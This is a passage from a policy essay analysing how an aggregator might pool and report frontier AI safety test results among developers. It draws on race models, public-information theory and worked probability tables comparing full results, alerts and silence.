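| Capability matters a lot (μ = 5), low enmity (*e* = 0.25) | 0% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Cutting safety matters more (μ = 1), high enmity (*e* = 1) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
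| Cutting safety matters more (μ = 1), low enmity (*e* = 0.25) | 20% | 58% | 45% |

Complete ignorance of capabilities is never riskier than the alternatives, but developers who test their own models already know their own capabilities. A pool could also show them everyone else's. That raises the risk when capability matters a lot, because two teams are much more likely to be close together at the top than all five are to be weak. It lowers the risk when cutting safety matters more and enmity is low, because even a small lead then lets the leader be careful.

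*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-country version of this race. A setting called decisiveness controls how reliably the country with the higher score wins. A country whose score is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and more than 99% of the time at 10. In the case the paper plots, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, cutting safety adds too little to a country's chance of winning, even in a close race.

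Cold War history illustrates both effects. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States rushed to build missiles because it thought it was behind. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4, so accurate information might have prevented the rush. But when the Soviets launched Sputnik, the United States learned that it was in a close race and sped up its own satellite programme. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since many other things influenced both governments.

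The frontier AI market is probably not very decisive for now, since a developer that launches a week late can still win customers. It would become more decisive if a small lead let one company automate its research and leave the others behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is riskier when the loser's safety choices matter as well as the winner's. This is worrying for AI because several companies release models and any of them could cause harm.

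Some behavioural evidence suggests that news of a rival's position could matter. In the laboratory race with 338 participants, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent did. But this finding came from exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses.

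Secrecy also has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it can undermine the trust developers need to reach agreements. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities, it also makes mutual restraint harder, but only when the risk is intermediate. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies Armstrong's model to companies considering a pledge to share very large profits. It finds that they will accept a less attractive pledge when the race is more dangerous. Learning that a race is close could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if it also makes the race worse.

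Telling developers that a rival has stopped can also have mixed effects. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms with intermediate trust in each other may stop early when news travels slowly. When news travels somewhat faster, each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first, and early stopping returns only when news travels very fast.

The race models cover knowledge of capabilities. They assume that every team already understands how its precautions affect the risk, so they leave out the main benefit of pooling, which is learning about the danger. An aggregator can also, to some extent, share information about dangers without revealing developers' relative capabilities. Developers would learn a lot about who is ahead from a table of hacking scores, but little from a warning that a certain wording gets past models' refusals.

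### When good news reaches everyone at once

Suppose the five developers in the earlier example are cautious and release only if they think the chance of danger is below 25%. Without a pool, none of them ever releases. Now suppose an aggregator collects all five results before anyone decides, and announces only whether most were "safe".

If the announcement is "mostly safe", a developer whose own test found no danger puts the chance of danger at 14%, and one whose test found danger puts it at 23%. All five developers then release. If the technology is dangerous, this happens 16% of the time.

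Most of that risk comes from leaving out the count. If the aggregator reported that three results were "safe" and two were "danger", the developers would put the chance of danger at 30% and hold back. They would then release a dangerous technology only 3% of the time, but hold back a safe one 47% of the time instead of 16%.

Developers could also limit the damage by staggering their releases, though antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on the order themselves. A government tester could ask one company to release to a small group of users first and watch for problems before others follow.

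### Giving a shared signal too much weight

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who each receive one private signal and one public signal about the same fact. Each person wants to act on the truth but also to act like everyone else. The public signal helps with both, because it gives information about the fact and everyone has seen it.

If the public signal has precision α (1 divided by its variance), the private signals have precision β, and *r* is the strength of the wish to match others, from 0 to 1, people give the public signal this weight:

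α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

The most accurate weight would be α / (α + β). In the table, β is 1 and *r* is 0.8.

| Precision of the public signal | Weight people give it | Most accurate weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | – | – | 1 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 9% | 1.56 |
| 1 | 83% | 50% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 96% | 83% | 0.19 |

When people want to match one another's decisions, a weak public signal makes those decisions worse, even though everyone interprets it rationally. AI developers could also want to match one another, since a company loses customers if it delays alone and takes the blame if it releases alone and something goes wrong.

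*Social Value of Public Information* (Svensson, 2005), a reply with the same main title, objects that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. If the public and private signals are equally precise, people do better with the public signal than without it, as in the table. Morris, Shin and Tong reply by treating the dispute as one about the size of the effect. A pool of several good tests would support Svensson's view, because it should be more precise than any single developer's evidence, so giving it too much weight would do little harm. But a hurried government test could be much less precise than the developer's own, and publishing it could do harm.

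The answer may also depend on the authority's powers. James and Lawler (2007) found that, in their version of the model, a central bank that can act directly on its information should never disclose it. By analogy, a government that can block dangerous releases might have less need to tell developers what it knows. The US testing process is voluntary, so information is one of its main tools.

### One tester's blind spot

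If every developer relies on the same government test, they all share its mistakes. Suppose the test misses a danger 15% of the time and raises false alarms at the same rate. Adding a second, equally accurate assessor who could raise an alarm alone would cut missed dangers to about 2% if the two assessors' errors were independent, or 9% if the correlation between their errors were 0.5. False alarms would rise to 28% with independent errors or 21% with correlated ones.

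The US process has no such check. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that no outside expert can catch errors because the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

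The proposal would give the assessors more independence from developers than from the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The centres already work with the agencies that Executive Order 14409 put in charge of the benchmark. If the centres only checked how the NSA had scored its own test, they could miss the same dangers the test missed. They would add more if they designed different tests or compared the NSA's findings with those of UK AISI.

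### Taking a completed test for approval

A developer may see that the government has tested a rival's model and assume that it passed. Suppose the test is right 85% of the time and the technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If developers always held back after a bad result, seeing a release would lower the estimated chance of danger from 50% to 15%. If they released anyway after half of bad results, the estimate would fall only to 38%.

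The test may also cover only some dangers, as the NSA's cyber benchmark does. Testers could reduce this confusion by publishing what they tested, how long they had and what they left out, even if the results had to stay secret. Stating that a completed test isn't approval would also help, but probably less, because companies that pass have an incentive to advertise that they did.

### What the aggregator could return

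The aggregator could send its members full results, a statistical summary, an alert when several developers see the same danger, or private advice for each developer:

| What developers receive | Information conveyed | Capability leaked | Chance of false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full results for each model | Most, including how the tests worked | High, since it shows who is ahead and by how much | Low if developers allow for shared errors |
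| Statistical summary | How common a danger is and how strong the evidence is | Moderate, since members of a small pool may work out one another's scores | Moderate, since an average can hide one dangerous model |
| Alert | Whether enough developers saw the same danger | Low, though it suggests that several models share an ability | High if developers can't tell why there is no alert |
| Private advice | What matters for one developer's model | Low if the advice leaves out rivals' results | Varies, since no one else can check the advice |

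*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a decision-maker acting alone does at least as well with a more informative signal as with a less informative one, whatever their aims. When several people respond to one another, more information can leave someone worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) shows that in some games, a player is worse off with an informed AI that can publicly reveal what it knows than without the AI.

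The economist Roger Myerson showed in the 1980s that a trusted mediator can reproduce any result people could reach by communicating. Everyone privately tells the mediator what they know, and the mediator privately recommends an action to each person. This works only if no one can gain by lying to the mediator or ignoring the advice. In a safety pool, the mediator could tell one developer to retest its model on laboratory procedures without revealing which rival had the problem. But the developer would ignore advice to hold back its model if it expected to do better by releasing it.

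In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied a sender who chooses in advance which message to send for each kind of evidence. The receiver knows this rule and reasons correctly, but the sender can still influence the decision by sending the same message for weak and strong evidence. This influence is limited because the receiver's probabilities after each message must average out to the one it started with, so the receiver won't take alarms seriously if the sender raises them all the time.

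### A case where an alert works better than full results

The five developers under commercial pressure release unless they think the chance of danger is above 75%. If the aggregator reports the exact number of "danger" results, they still release when there are three, so they release 47% of dangerous technologies.

Now suppose the aggregator sends only an alert, whenever three or more tests indicate danger. The developers don't know whether three, four or five tests did. After an alert, the chance of danger is 84% on average. Even for a developer whose own test was "safe", it is 77%, so all five hold back. They now release a dangerous technology only 16% of the time.

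The alert works because it groups the weaker cases, which these developers would ignore, with stronger ones that they wouldn't. For cautious developers, the same grouping does harm:

| Developers | What the pool returns | Release a dangerous technology | Hold back a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure (hold above 75%) | Exact count | 47% | 3% |
| Under pressure (hold above 75%) | Alert only | 16% | 16% |
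| Cautious (hold above 25%) | Exact count | 3% | 47% |
| Cautious (hold above 25%) | Alert only | 16% | 16% |

Aggregators may not know which kind of developer they are dealing with, because companies don't always publish their thresholds. They could advise each developer privately and tailor the message to it, but a developer that discovered it was getting less information than its rivals would probably stop trusting the advice.

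The alert also has to be strong enough evidence that developers will act on it. If the aggregator sent an alert whenever two tests indicated danger, a developer whose own test result was "safe" would estimate only a 53% chance of danger and release anyway.

The aggregator must also stick to its rule. If it saw four or five "danger" results, it would be tempted to report the number because the evidence would be stronger. But developers would soon learn that a plain alert meant exactly three and go back to ignoring it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes a similar problem, in which an informed AI can't credibly stay silent unless it has committed to do so beforehand.

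### What developers learn when no alert comes

If developers know that the aggregator has reviewed all five results, its silence lowers the estimated chance of danger from 50% to 16% on average, or to 23% for a developer whose own test found danger.

Silence from the aggregator is much weaker evidence of safety if the review might be unfinished. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the aggregator hasn't looked at the results yet. The chance of danger is then 39% on average, and 60% for the developer whose own test found danger. If that developer took the silence as an all-clear, it would underestimate the chance of danger by more than half.

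The aggregator should therefore send a dated message even when it has no alert, stating which danger it reviewed, how many developers supplied results and whether the review is complete. If only three of the five had contributed, for example, developers would know that the lack of an alert did not reflect results from the whole industry. The message could still leave out scores, company names and launch dates.
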